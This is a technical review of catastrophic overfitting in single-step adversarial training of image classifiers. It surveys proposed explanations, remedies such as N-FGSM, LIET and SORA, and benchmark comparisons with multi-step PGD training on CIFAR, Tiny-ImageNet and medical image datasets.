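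One epoch of training on clean images, a standard treatment for backdoors, restored collapsed networks to stable training, but the collapse tended to return. This differs from a planted backdoor because in FGSM training the network keeps generating the perturbations itself. Collapsed networks also contained weights far from their layer's average, and penalizing these outliers prevented the collapse. The same penalty raised clean accuracy on an unlearnable version of CIFAR-10 from 10.05% to 86.48% for perturbations of size 6/255, but only to 46.57% at 8/255. Both problems therefore involve large weights, at least when the perturbations are small.

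### Features that several classes share

Wei, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, mainly sought to explain robust overfitting, the slower decline in robustness seen in multi-step training. They distinguish features specific to one class from those shared by several, such as the wheels of cars and trucks. Shared features help rule out classes that lack them, but they also raise the scores of wrong classes that have them. Once the training loss is low, the network can reduce it further by no longer using shared features.

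Their measure uses the last layer, where the score of class i is the sum of the terms W_ij·g_j(x) over all features j. Here g_j(x) is the strength of feature j in the image x, and W_ij is the weight of that feature for class i. They average these terms over the attacked images of each class, compute the cosine similarity between every two classes, and add up the positive values. With ten classes, the total ranges from 0 to 90.

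In multi-step training at 8/255, the total was 25.6 when the network was most robust and 9.0 at the end of training. In single-step training, it fell to 2.1 after the collapse. This fits the idea that collapsed networks forget robust features, but Wei and colleagues did not cause or prevent a collapse by changing the shared features. Networks trained without any attack also have low totals, so the 2.1 may simply reflect a lack of robustness. Their theory cannot resolve this because it concerns a linear model, where a single step is already about as good as many.

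Two other explanations are equally general. *On the Over-Memorization During Natural, Robust and Catastrophic Overfitting* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2023) attributes all three kinds of overfitting to the network's excessive memorization of particular training patterns. *Improving Fast Adversarial Training Paradigm* (Gui, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) attributes catastrophic overfitting to an imbalance between the inner maximization and the outer minimization, and reports that it correlates with the training loss.

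### Following the weights through a collapse

Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, recorded the collapse in finer detail than most earlier work. Pan trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with plain FGSM at 8/255 and saved two sets of weights every 100 batches: the current weights w and a running average w̄, which the training updates after every batch:

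w̄ ← 0.9995·w̄ + 0.0005·w

In the 100 batches around the collapse, accuracy against ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The cosine similarity between the FGSM direction and a PGD direction fell from 0.82 to 0.00. The PGD accuracy of a network with the averaged weights stayed between 44% and 46%.

The running average stayed stable because the last 100 batches contribute only about 5% of it, so it could not have reflected such a fast change. Pan also examined the training curves of 11 collapsed CIFAR-10 runs from an earlier benchmark. The average also collapsed in four of them, 6 to 24 epochs later, and had not collapsed by the end of training in the other seven.

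To find out how the training loss changes on the way to a collapse, Pan moved in a straight line from the averaged weights to the current ones:

w(a) = w̄ + a·(w − w̄), with a between 0 and 1

At each point along the line, Pan computed fresh FGSM perturbations and measured the loss. For 12 pairs of saved weights, six from before the collapse and six from after it, the training loss stayed within 7.5% of its usual level. On the six lines from after the collapse, the network lost 69% to 77% of its PGD accuracy, mostly over the last 40% of the line. Because the training loss was not lower at the collapsed end, Pan concludes that the network drifted along a direction in which the loss is nearly flat, rather than finding a better solution.

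The percentage somewhat understates the change in the loss. Training used label smoothing of 0.4, which spreads part of the target probability over the wrong classes, so the loss cannot fall below about 1.44. Random guessing gives a loss of 2.30. At a loss of 1.9, a 7.5% change would be 0.14, about a sixth of the range from 1.44 to 2.30. The contrast with the drop in robustness is still large.

Measurements every 50 batches also showed a possible warning, as the similarity between the FGSM and PGD directions fell from 0.79 to 0.32 over the 200 to 300 batches before PGD accuracy dropped. This is hard to reconcile with the value of 0.82 at the last checkpoint before the collapse. Pan smoothed the curves from these measurements, which can make a sudden fall look gradual and seem to start earlier, so the length of the warning is uncertain. In two runs, the variance of the similarity rose at least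 150-fold during the last 3,000 batches before the collapse, which is further evidence of early trouble.

Images lost robustness at different times. Of the validation images that had been robust, 16% became vulnerable at least 100 batches before the median image. The network had classified most of these by a narrow margin. Weak multi-step attacks did not reveal catastrophic overfitting. Accuracy under three steps of 2/255, which cannot reach the edge of the perturbation budget, rose to 86% while ten steps broke the network.

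### Resetting the weights to their average

Pan's remedy replaces the current weights with the running average when robustness drops. After each epoch, the training program measures PGD accuracy on 1,000 validation images and resets the weights if accuracy is more than eight percentage points below its best value so far. It waits at least three epochs between resets and resets the weights at most five times.

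A threshold that is too low does little harm: thresholds of three and five points still gave AutoAttack accuracies of about 50%. A threshold that is too high can delay the reset too long. In runs that did not collapse, accuracy never fell more than 6.5 points below its best, while in the first epoch of every observed collapse it fell at least 9.6. In one run, a threshold of eight points gave a final AutoAttack accuracy of 50.61%. With a threshold of ten, the reset came an epoch later, after the average had deteriorated, and the final accuracy was 7.94%.

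Pan combined the reset with a method that also penalizes differences between the network's outputs for clean and attacked images, rather than with plain FGSM training. This method collapsed in two of four CIFAR-10 runs without the reset rule and in none of four with it, and mean AutoAttack accuracy with the rule was 50.45%. But a reset occurred in only one of those four runs. Another random seed had collapsed without the rule and did not collapse with it, even though no reset took place, so that difference must be due to chance. A separate control supports the reset itself. Replacing the weights at epoch 18, without checking for a drop, prevented collapse in a run that would otherwise have collapsed and gave 49.99% accuracy.

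For plain FGSM training, the rule produced only 38.34%, about the same as simply keeping the averaged weights. The average also drifts here, so each reset returns the network to weights that are already heading toward collapse. With no limit on resets, Pan's program made 68 in 100 epochs. Pulling the weights continuously toward the average ended with 0.00%.

This failure matters for the explanation too, because Pan measured the drift in plain FGSM training and demonstrated the remedy with another method. Three propositions connect the two:

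- Training exerts almost no force along a direction in which its loss is flat, so random noise can move the weights that way.
- If the drift has no persistent bias, it largely cancels out in the running average.
- Returning to the average therefore restores robustness and hardly changes the training loss.

Pan calls the propositions informal, and the reasoning has gaps. Training holds the perturbations fixed when it computes the gradient, but Pan recomputed them at each point on the line. The loss jumps whenever a recomputed perturbation changes sign, and the gradient does not include those jumps, so training could be pushing the weights along a line where the loss looks flat.

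The claim about averaging is also too strong. It rests on two incompatible assumptions: that the drift is stationary, meaning that its typical size stays constant, and that its squared size grows in proportion to the number of steps T. If the weights follow an unbiased random walk with steps of variance σ², the squared size of their plain average over time also grows, as roughly σ²T/3. In that case, averaging delays and reduces the drift but does not stop it, which fits the four runs in which the average eventually collapsed. Pan also acknowledges that the drift in plain FGSM training has a persistent bias, and the propositions do not explain its source.

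### How the explanations fit together

The accounts concern different stages of a collapse, so several of them can be true at once:

| Explanation | Source | Role in the collapse | Causal test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interacting features | Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues | Initial cause | Adding patterns to images causes a collapse |
| Self-fitting | He and colleagues | Mechanism that keeps FGSM accuracy high | Removing one channel ends it and delays the next collapse |
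| Shortcuts in early layers | Lin and colleagues | Mechanism, located in large weights | Deleting the weights ends most resistance to FGSM |
| Backdoor trigger | Zhao and colleagues | Mechanism, by analogy | Penalizing class-wide patterns prevents a collapse |
| Loss of shared features | Wei and colleagues | Symptom | None |
| Weight drift | Pan | Description of the path | Resetting the weights works for one method but not for plain FGSM |

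In the most plausible sequence, features first interact in a way that raises the curvature until FGSM perturbs images in useless directions. Training then no longer pushes the network to keep its robust features, and a few large weights in the early layers let it classify FGSM images by their perturbations. Researchers have produced only the beginning of this sequence at will by changing the data, and only with artificial patterns.

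Lin et al. and He et al. found the weights decisive for catastrophic overfitting in early layers, while Pan found that the eight weight arrays that changed most were all in the later half of the network and accounted for 58% of the total change. These findings may be compatible. More than 90% of a ResNet-18's weights are in the later half, so most of the change would be there even if a few early weights caused most of the loss of robustness. Restoring the arrays that had changed most raised PGD accuracy from 4.3% to only 13.3%, compared with 40.9% before the collapse.

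The other disagreement is about what moves the weights. If the collapse is a shortcut, training should push the network toward it, whereas Pan describes a drift that training fails to counteract. The three FGSM runs that Pan followed all collapsed between epochs 19 and 21, which is more regular than one would expect from chance alone. The loss may also be flat along the path at first, with the network benefiting only later, once it has learned to use the perturbations.

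To help decide between a push and random drift, researchers could restart many copies of one network from several hundred batches before its collapse, each with the training images in a different order. If random drift is responsible, the copies should move in different directions and collapse at widely varying times, if at all. A push should move them in similar directions, and it should weaken when the interfering features are removed from the images. Measuring the random-label success rate and the early layers' singular values every 25 batches in the same runs would also show whether self-fitting and large weights appear before FGSM starts to fail or only afterward.

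## Remedies for catastrophic overfitting, 2020 to 2026

GradAlign prevents catastrophic overfitting but makes FGSM training take about three times as long. Most later remedies are meant to provide the same stability in close to the training time of plain FGSM. They change the noise, the starting point, the loss, the gradient or the step size. Some are based on a proposed cause of the overfitting, and others were found by trial and error.

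### Wider noise without clipping

FGSM-RS draws its random start from inside the perturbation budget and clips the result back into it. N-FGSM, which de Jorge, Bibi and colleagues (2022), in *Make Some Noise*, proposed, drops both limits:

x_noisy = x + η, with η uniform between −k and k for each pixel value

x_adv = x_noisy + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x_noisy, y))

The default noise bound is k = 2ε, and the default step size is α = ε. De Jorge and colleagues treat the noise as data augmentation, like random cropping, and only the sign step as an attack, so they see no reason to keep the perturbed image within ε of the clean one. Clipping can also cancel the sign step. If the noise raises a pixel value by 1.8ε and the sign step adds another ε, clipping reduces the total change to ε, the same result as clipping the noise alone.

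Training with N-FGSM takes about as long as with FGSM-RS and a third as long as with GradAlign. On PreAct ResNet-18, N-FGSM showed no catastrophic overfitting at any budget up to 16/255 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 or up to 12/255 on SVHN. Its robust accuracy matched or exceeded GradAlign's against a 50-step PGD attack run from ten starts.

This result is hard to reconcile with Andriushchenko and Flammarion's view that a random start helps by shortening the perturbation. If the noise does not affect the gradient's signs, N-FGSM typically changes a pixel value by √(4ε²/3 + ε²), or 1.53ε, compared with 0.89ε for FGSM-RS. De Jorge and colleagues found by experiment that wider noise was necessary, and explained this only afterward by noting that the loss surface stays about as smooth as with GradAlign.

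Niu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Fast Adversarial Training with Noise Augmentation*, arrived at nearly the same method by simplifying GradAlign. They compared the network's logits on attacked versions of clean and noisy images instead of comparing gradients, which halved the training time. Then they dropped the comparison and trained only on the attacked noisy images. At 16/255 on CIFAR-10, a PreAct ResNet-18 reached 29.4% accuracy under PGD and 21.2% under AutoAttack.

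Niu and colleagues attribute the improvement to better local linearity rather than more varied training images, because Cutout, Mixup and CutMix, which erase, blend or paste parts of images, all left robust accuracy at 0.0%. Their explanation agrees with the smooth loss surfaces in the N-FGSM experiments.

### Starting from earlier perturbations

*Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022) notes that two-step PGD is the same as FGSM started from an FGSM perturbation. Such a start produces better attacks but costs an extra gradient. The paper's method, FGSM-PGI, avoids that cost by reusing a perturbation δ_prev from earlier in training:

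δ ← clip(δ_prev + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x + δ_prev, y)), −ε, ε)

The price is memory. Keeping one perturbation for every CIFAR-10 training image means storing about 154 million numbers.

In *Mitigating Error Amplification in Fast Adversarial Training*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reported that a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 reached 48.6% robust accuracy under AutoAttack with FGSM-PGI, compared with 44.5% with N-FGSM. FGSM-PGI is based on the view that weak training attacks cause catastrophic overfitting, but it does not eliminate it. In experiments for the later method LIET, the robust accuracy of FGSM-PGI fell to 0.1% at 16/255.

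LIET is based on the finding that FGSM perturbations contain information about the image's label. In 2025, *Mitigating Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training via Label Information Elimination* reported that this information can transfer between images after catastrophic overfitting. LIET computes an FGSM perturbation on a plain gray image for each class. For each training batch, it adds or subtracts the perturbation for each image's true class, with equal probability, and computes the attack's gradient on the result. This reduces the label information in the training perturbation. LIET also penalizes differences between the model's outputs for clean and attacked images.

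The evidence for the stated cause is much stronger at large perturbation budgets. On the paper's index of transfer, a perturbation computed on a gray image scored 82% after collapses at 16/255, with wide variation between runs. After collapses at 8/255 it scored only 54%, close to the roughly 50% for a perturbation computed on a noise image.

On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, LIET reached 50.0% accuracy under AutoAttack at a perturbation budget of 8/255 and 25.2% at 16/255. Multi-step PGD training with the same weight averaging reached 50.3% and 25.1%, but took 358 minutes, compared with 101 for LIET and 74 for plain FGSM training. LIET used different settings for penalty strength, label smoothing and added noise at the two budgets, and some of these settings also varied between datasets.

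### Penalties on the outputs and the loss

NuAT, which Sriramanan and colleagues introduced in 2021, penalizes changes in the network's outputs across a whole batch:

L(θ, x, y) + λ‖f(x_adv) − f(x)‖_*

The outputs f form a matrix with one row per image, and the nuclear norm ‖·‖_* is the sum of its singular values. Suppose an attack changes the outputs for two images by vectors of length 1. The nuclear norm of the change is 1.41 if the vectors point the same way and 2 if they are perpendicular, so varied changes are penalized more. The penalty is meant to make the function smoother near each image, and the attack maximizes a loss that includes the same term.

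NuAT's results depend heavily on the network. Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) reran it on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 in *SORA*. A PreAct ResNet-18 reached 45.9% accuracy under AutoAttack, close to the 46.2% from ten-step PGD training, but an ordinary ResNet-18 averaged 18.6% and a wide ResNet 7.1%. The recommended λ = 4 also made training fail on datasets with many more than ten classes, so they lowered it to 1.

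ELLE, from Rocamora and colleagues in 2024, follows directly from the link between collapse and lost linearity. It draws two random points x_a and x_b inside the budget and a third point x_c between them:

x_c = (1 − a)x_a + a·x_b, with a uniform between 0 and 1

E = [ L(x_c) − (1 − a)L(x_a) − a·L(x_b) ]²

If the loss is linear, E is zero. If it is quadratic with Hessian H, the bracket equals −½a(1 − a)dᵀHd, where d = x_b − x_a, so the penalty measures curvature along a random line. It requires three forward passes but, unlike GradAlign, no second derivatives. In the same reruns, ELLE still needed about twice the time and three times the memory of a method without a penalty. The penalty can also grow large enough to cause numerical overflow, particularly in wide networks. On CIFAR-100, a wide ResNet trained with ELLE ended with 2.2% clean accuracy.

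A third penalty concerns abnormal adversarial examples, images whose loss falls when FGSM attacks them:

L(x + η + δ) < L(x + η)

Here η is the random start and δ the gradient step. These images become more common during a collapse. Lin, Yu and Liu, who also worked on the study of large weights in early layers, designed a penalty called AAER that targets them:

λ₁ · (n/m) · [ λ₂A + λ₃ max(B_abnormal − B_normal, 0) ]

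Of the m images in a batch, n are abnormal. A is the average fall in their loss, and B is the average squared change in the logits within each group. The penalty is zero when no image is abnormal, and computing it takes no extra passes through the network.

AAER may act late. In one FGSM run that Teymourian and colleagues tracked, the share of abnormal images began to rise only after accuracy under FGSM and PGD had diverged. When they added AAER to N-FGSM, CIFAR-10 accuracy under AutoAttack stayed at 44.0%, so most of the stability on that dataset seems to come from N-FGSM's noise. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, adding AAER raised accuracy from 15.5% to 17.2%.

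### Ignoring small gradients and changing the norm

FGSM changes a pixel value by the full ε even when its gradient entry is close to zero and a slight change in the input could reverse the entry's sign. ZeroGrad, introduced by Golgooni and colleagues in 2021, leaves such pixel values unchanged. Its companion method, MultiGrad, computes gradients from three random starts and changes only the pixel values for which all three signs agree. This takes about three times the memory.

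ZeroGrad needs a cutoff for each dataset, and the recommended values are 0.35 for CIFAR-10 and 0.45 for CIFAR-100. When De Jorge and colleagues chose the best cutoff for every dataset and budget, ZeroGrad never collapsed, but it was less robust than N-FGSM, especially at large budgets. MultiGrad still collapsed in some settings.

A smoother version of this idea is lp-FGSM, from Mehouachi and Jabari (2025), in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*. It uses the best attack on a linear loss under an Lp norm:

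δ_i = ε · sign(g_i) · (|g_i| / ‖g‖_q)^(q−1), where 1/p + 1/q = 1

For p between 2 (the normalized gradient) and infinity (FGSM), pixel values with small gradients change by less than the others.

Mehouachi and Jabari saw catastrophic overfitting mainly in L-infinity training. As an example, they compare an L-infinity budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 with an L2 budget of 32/255. A full FGSM step at 8/255 has an L2 length about 14 times that L2 budget, so either the norm or the perturbation size could explain the difference. In their conference abstract, *Adaptive Norm Selection Prevents Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, they limit the observation to small perturbations.

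They blame concentrated gradients, in which a few entries are much larger than the rest. Their measure, adapted from the participation ratio of quantum mechanics, is

PR₁ = (‖g‖₁ / ‖g‖₂)²

PR₁ ranges from 1, when the gradient has a single nonzero entry, to the number of pixel values d, when all its entries have the same magnitude. The cosine between the FGSM step and the gradient is √(PR₁/d), so the step aligns poorly with a gradient concentrated in a few entries. In a network undergoing catastrophic overfitting, PR₁ fell sharply as robustness disappeared.

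The method chooses p separately for each image, using

q = 1 + (τ√(d/PR₁) − 1) / ΔH

The target cosine τ corresponds to reducing the angle between the FGSM perturbation and the gradient by a fraction β. ΔH is a second, entropy-based measure of how unevenly the gradient is spread. For the three-pixel gradient (0.5, −0.2, 0.01), PR₁ is 1.74 and the angle between the FGSM perturbation and the gradient is about 40 degrees. With β = 0.1, the formula gives p ≈ 23, and the attack changes the three pixels by 0.99ε, −0.95ε and 0.83ε.

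No fixed p worked in every setting. Wide ResNets began to collapse between p = 16 and p = 32 on CIFAR-10, and at p = 16 on CIFAR-100. At p = 2 and p = 4, robust accuracy was only 20% to 40%. Lowering p also shortens the perturbation. For a CIFAR-10 image, the perturbation's L2 norm at p = 32 is at most 78% of FGSM's. Part of the benefit could therefore come from the shorter length, which is already known to delay collapse. A control that shortened each image's FGSM step to the same L2 norm would show how much of the benefit comes from length.

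The adaptive version costs about 2% more than FGSM training. Fine-tuning a ResNet-50 on ImageNet gave these robust accuracies under 50 steps of PGD, with the figures for the other methods taken from earlier work:

| Training | ε = 2/255 | ε = 4/255 | ε = 6/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 38.2% | 25.9% | 0.1% |
| FGSM-RS | 36.9% | 25.1% | 16.5% |
| N-FGSM | 38.1% | 26.3% | 17.1% |
| lp-FGSM | 37.9% | 28.4% | 19.8% |

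At 6/255, plain FGSM collapsed and FGSM-RS did not. Andriushchenko and Flammarion saw the reverse on ImageNet. Single runs near the point of collapse are poor evidence for ranking methods.

Mehouachi and Jabari present the method as needing neither noise nor a penalty, but their best CIFAR-10 result, 49.6% accuracy under AutoAttack, used both a noisy start and a penalty for inconsistent outputs. They set β, the method's one adjustable setting, to 0.01 for CIFAR-10 and 0.1 for CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, so it needs retuning.

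### Smaller budgets for uncertain images

Shorter steps help avoid catastrophic overfitting but give little protection at larger perturbation budgets. Shortening the step for every image may not be necessary.

Zhao and colleagues divided each CIFAR-10 batch into four groups according to the network's confidence in the true class. They raised the perturbation budget of one group to 16/255 and left the others at 8/255. Training tended to collapse when the larger budget went to the images with the lowest confidence, but not when it went to those with the highest. Because only one group's budget changed at a time, this is good evidence that uncertain images matter to the collapse. It also fits Pan's observation that images classified by a narrow margin lost their robustness early.

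DDG ranks the 128 images in a batch by confidence. About eight of the least confident receive a budget of 4/255, about eight of the most confident receive 12/255, and nearly all the others stay at 8/255. The text says the ranking runs from most to least confident, but with that order the printed formula would give the most confident images the smaller budget and the least confident the larger one, so the code presumably ranks them the other way. DDG also changes the training labels of misclassified images and adds a penalty on output changes.

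A ResNet-18 trained with DDG at 8/255 reached 60.4% accuracy under ten-step PGD, five points more than with FGSM-PGI. Under AutoAttack it reached 48.1%, half a point less than with FGSM-PGI. The lead under PGD therefore comes more from DDG's effect on that attack than from greater robustness.

### Overfitting to a fixed step size

Teymourian and colleagues tested a collapsed network with FGSM at many step sizes, not only the one used in training. Accuracy rose and fell sharply. These are results for a PreAct ResNet-18 trained with FGSM on CIFAR-10 at 8/255:

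| Test budget | 3/255 | 5/255 | 9/255 | 13/255 | 17/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under FGSM | 38.2% | 91.3% | 58.1% | 49.3% | 41.2% |
| Accuracy under PGD | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% |

Accuracy swung similarly for steps in the opposite direction, which should lower the loss. In another collapsed network, accuracy was high at a step of −2/255 and low at −6/255. Training with a larger ε moved the peak toward larger steps, and the pattern also appeared on other datasets.

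They call this epsilon overfitting and attribute it to training perturbations that all have the same large size. Kim and colleagues had found mistakes partway along the step, so they tested several fixed step lengths. SORA, short for second-order adaptive, instead estimates how far the loss keeps rising and sets the step size accordingly.

The estimate uses two gradients that training already computes, the input gradient g at the random start and the input gradient g′ at the attacked image. As in free training, the backward pass that updates the weights also yields g′. The alignment measure, PertAlign, is the cosine similarity of g and g′. It compares gradients before and after the attack step, whereas gradient alignment compares them across a random displacement. PertAlign adds almost no computation.

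For a small step of size α in a direction v, with H the Hessian,

1 − PertAlign ≈ (α²/2) · ‖h‖²

where h is the part of Hv/‖g‖ perpendicular to g. The measure therefore falls when curvature turns the gradient aside.

In one FGSM run, PertAlign began to drop at batch 3775, about 50 batches (an eighth of an epoch) before accuracy under FGSM and accuracy under PGD visibly separated. Gradient alignment and ELLE's measure started to move at around the same time as PertAlign, so PertAlign's advantage is that it takes less computation. Teymourian and colleagues suggest using it to decide when to switch to PGD in the recovery method from *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training*. This would avoid that method's compute-heavy PGD checks.

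To find the best step size, they use the second-order expansion of the loss along p = sign(g). If the curvature term is negative, the loss peaks at α* = −‖g‖₁/(pᵀHp). Since g′ ≈ g + αHp, the two gradients supply the missing curvature:

α* = α / (1 − p·g′/‖g‖₁)

In the earlier example, where the loss rises by 4t − 3t², the ratio p·g′/‖g‖₁ is −2/4, so the formula correctly puts the peak at two-thirds of the step. If the ratio is 1 or more, the loss does not curve downward and the formula gives no maximum, so SORA uses the largest step allowed.

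The training algorithm works as follows:

1. Add uniform noise between −ε and ε to the image and compute g there.
2. Draw a separate step size for each pixel value, uniformly between 0 and α*, and move by that amount in the direction of the gradient's sign.
3. Keep pixels in their valid range, without clipping the perturbation to ε.
4. Run the usual forward and backward pass on the attacked image, update the weights and keep g′.
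5. Set α* for the next batch to the smaller of 2ε and α₀/(1 − r), where r is a running average of p·g′/‖g‖₁, then update r with a weight of 0.05 on the newest value.

Using an estimate from earlier batches saves a pass but assumes that curvature changes little from one update to the next. The algorithm also replaces the step α in the numerator with a constant, α₀ = 0.02, so α* is no longer the exact peak of the quadratic. At ε = 8/255, with pixels scaled from 0 to 1, the step shrinks only when r falls below about 0.68, and at r = 0 the step is about 5/255.

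On CIFAR-10, SORA chose the maximum of 2ε almost throughout. Its success there comes from random step sizes without clipping, much like N-FGSM, and the curvature estimate played almost no part. The estimate matters on PathMNIST, a set of 28-by-28 images of colorectal tissue in nine classes. Removing parts of the method there gave these accuracies under ten-step PGD:

| Version of SORA | Accuracy under PGD |
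|---|---|
| Full method | 45.6% |
| Without random step sizes for each pixel value | 45.4% |
| With clamped step sizes | 34.1% |
| Without the curvature-based step size | 17.2% |

Judging by these figures, most of the improvement comes from adapting the step size, although Teymourian and colleagues stress the variety of the perturbations. Removing the random step sizes reduced performance by only 0.2 points.

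The main comparison used PreAct ResNet-18 at 8/255:

| Clean / AutoAttack accuracy | CIFAR-10 | PathMNIST | ImageNet, 100 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| N-FGSM | 79.1% / 44.0% | 74.9% / 1.9% | 49.4% / 15.5% |
| AAER | 79.4% / 44.0% | 81.4% / 1.9% | 48.3% / 17.2% |
| SORA | 79.9% / 43.8% | 84.9% / 35.5% | 57.3% / 18.6% |

SORA is sometimes less robust than N-FGSM but more accurate on clean images. On Tiny ImageNet, a wide ResNet trained with SORA reached 14.3% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 16.6% for N-FGSM. On CIFAR-10 at 16/255, SORA's accuracy under PGD was 27.1%, compared with 29.2% for N-FGSM. SORA's clean accuracy was about six points higher in both cases.

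### The cost of retuning

Teymourian and colleagues argue that a method is not fast if each new dataset requires several trial runs. To measure the problem, they varied the settings of earlier methods on PathMNIST at 8/255. The table gives accuracy under ten-step PGD, including CIFAR-10 results where they tested the same settings there:

| Method | PathMNIST, default | PathMNIST, best setting | CIFAR-10, default | CIFAR-10, setting best for PathMNIST |
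|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradAlign | 0.8% | 8.7% | 47.0% | – |
| ZeroGrad | 5.7% | 16.4% | 47.8% | – |
| AAER | 23.8% | 32.6% | 48.6% | – |
| N-FGSM | 18.8% | 37.1% | 48.7% | 39.8% |
| ELLE | 40.5% | 44.2% | 45.1% | 40.7% |
| SORA | 45.6% | 46.9% | 48.7% | 45.2% |

GradAlign and ZeroGrad failed on PathMNIST at every setting tried, judged against the 18.6% that a classifier can score under any attack by giving every image the same label. Halving the length of N-FGSM's gradient step improved its results there greatly but lowered its score on CIFAR-10 by nine points. ELLE remained useful with little retuning.

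SORA used the same settings for every dataset, but Teymourian and colleagues had chosen α₀ and the averaging weight on PathMNIST, where SORA's lead is largest. Raising α₀ from 0.02 to 0.05 reduced its accuracy there from 45.6% to 19.9%. A fairer test of its generality would use datasets on which nobody had tuned any of the methods.

Retuning a single-step method can use up the time it saves. N-FGSM needs two passes per weight update and ten-step PGD training needs 11, so six trial runs of N-FGSM take more compute than one PGD run of the same length. On PathMNIST, ten-step PGD training reached 50.7% accuracy under AutoAttack.

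## Single-step and multi-step training compared under equal conditions, 2025 and 2026

Published robustness scores vary a lot even for a single method. For N-FGSM on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, Teymourian and colleagues measured 44.0% accuracy under AutoAttack, and Pan and Yao measured 47.8%. You and Lee (2025), in *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness*, report 45.2% in their main results and 49.0% in an appendix, both for a ResNet-18. These scores span five points, while only 2.7 points separate N-FGSM from the best method in Pan and Yao's tests.

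Pan and Yao blame factors other than the training method. Papers and leaderboard entries differ in network design, training length, optimizer, learning rate schedule and image augmentation. Leading entries also increasingly train on hundreds of millions of synthetic images, which may resemble the test images closely enough to inflate the scores.

### The FastAT Benchmark

In April 2026, Pan and Yao released the FastAT Benchmark, which reimplements 21 training methods in one codebase. It uses a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and a PreAct ResNet-18 for Tiny-ImageNet. Every method trains for 100 epochs with the same optimizer, schedule and augmentation and no extra data. The budget is 8/255, and each score is the mean of three runs with different random seeds. These are some of the CIFAR-10 results, with the standard deviation between runs:

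| Training | Clean | AutoAttack | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 69.2% | 37.3% ± 0.3 | 1,996 |
| FGSM-RS | 77.7% | 43.1% ± 5.3 | 1,902 |
| Free | 75.2% | 44.3% ± 0.2 | 1,979 |
| N-FGSM | 78.6% | 47.8% ± 0.4 | 1,941 |
| LIET | 80.7% | 50.0% ± 0.2 | 2,605 |
| NuAT | 81.0% | 50.1% ± 0.2 | 2,937 |
| PGD | 85.4% | 44.3% ± 0.1 | 6,954 |
| PGD with weight averaging | 82.4% | 50.5% ± 0.2 | 7,027 |

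Whether a fast method matches PGD depends on which version of PGD it is compared with. Fifteen of the 19 faster methods scored higher than plain PGD, although free training's margin was only 0.01 points. None scored as high as PGD with weight averaging, but LIET and NuAT came within half a point of it in about 40% of its training time.

Pan and Yao write that they applied weight averaging to every method, but reporting two PGD rows makes sense only if the lower one omits it. The single-step methods used averaging, so the fair comparison is with the 50.5% PGD row.

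The choice of attack also affects the ranking. Under 50 steps of PGD, LIET beat PGD training with weight averaging, 56.0% to 54.2%. Kim and colleagues' method, which tests several perturbation lengths, reached 51.5% under that attack but only 38.3% under AutoAttack.

Some conditions still favor the fast methods. The PGD rows don't include the output penalties used in LIET and NuAT. TRADES, a multi-step method with such a penalty, reached 50.2% accuracy under AutoAttack in You and Lee's experiments, compared with 48.3% for ordinary ten-step PGD training. The benchmark also fixes the number of epochs rather than computing time, although Wong and colleagues showed in 2020 that PGD training can do well on a much shorter schedule.

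### Results on other datasets

| AutoAttack accuracy | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| N-FGSM | 47.8% | 24.9% | 18.8% |
| LIET | 50.0% | 26.6% | 19.9% |
| NuAT | 50.1% | 14.4% | 10.2% |
| PGD | 44.3% | 21.4% | 17.0% |
| PGD with weight averaging | 50.5% | 26.9% | 19.8% |

Among the fast methods, NuAT ranked first on CIFAR-10 but last on CIFAR-100, and on Tiny-ImageNet it had about half the accuracy of LIET. Pan and Yao still describe the rankings as broadly stable across datasets.

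Later experiments by Pan suggest that the strength of NuAT's penalty is the cause. Pan's weight-reset method includes a similar penalty, and with that penalty's coefficient set to 4.0, it scored only 11.2% on CIFAR-100 and 7.8% on Tiny-ImageNet. Lowering the coefficient to 1.25 and 1.0, respectively, and adjusting a second penalty on CIFAR-100 raised these scores to 27.15% and 20.47%, both slightly above PGD training with weight averaging. The resets had almost no effect, because robustness never dropped far enough to trigger one.

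This is the best result for fast training in the comparison, but it does not quite show that fast training beats multi-step training. Pan tuned the fast method but took the PGD result from the benchmark without retuning. With the settings Pan tried first on CIFAR-100, the fast method averaged 26.1%. Tuning added about a point, four times the method's final lead over PGD.

Training time and memory use also change with the dataset. On Tiny-ImageNet, GradAlign took 35,944 seconds, while PGD training with weight averaging took 28,573. FGSM-PGI, which stores earlier perturbations, needed 18.6 GB of memory on that dataset, compared with 4.6 GB for LIET.

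On medical images, the gap between single-step and multi-step training ranged from 0.4 to about 15 points. Teymourian and colleagues trained a PreAct ResNet-18 on TissueMNIST, a set of small medical images, and N-FGSM reached 48.2% accuracy under AutoAttack, against 48.6% for ten-step PGD. On PathMNIST, another such set, the gap between SORA and ten-step PGD was about 15 points.

Two-step PGD, which the FastAT Benchmark leaves out, reached 40.8% on PathMNIST, closing about a third of that gap. On that dataset, it beat every single-step method on all four convolutional networks that Teymourian and colleagues tried. It takes three passes per weight update instead of two, so it is a natural competitor for the slower single-step methods.

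### How checkpoint selection can hide a collapse

For each run, the benchmark keeps the checkpoint with the highest accuracy under ten-step PGD on 1,000 or 2,000 held-out validation images. This is a reasonable form of early stopping, but the final score may not reflect the model's performance at the end of training.

All three plain FGSM runs that Pan followed under the benchmark's protocol collapsed around epoch 20 of 100. The CIFAR-10 table doesn't show this instability, because its 37.3%, with a spread of only 0.3 points, is the accuracy of averaged weights from the best checkpoint. The final weights would have had almost no robustness.

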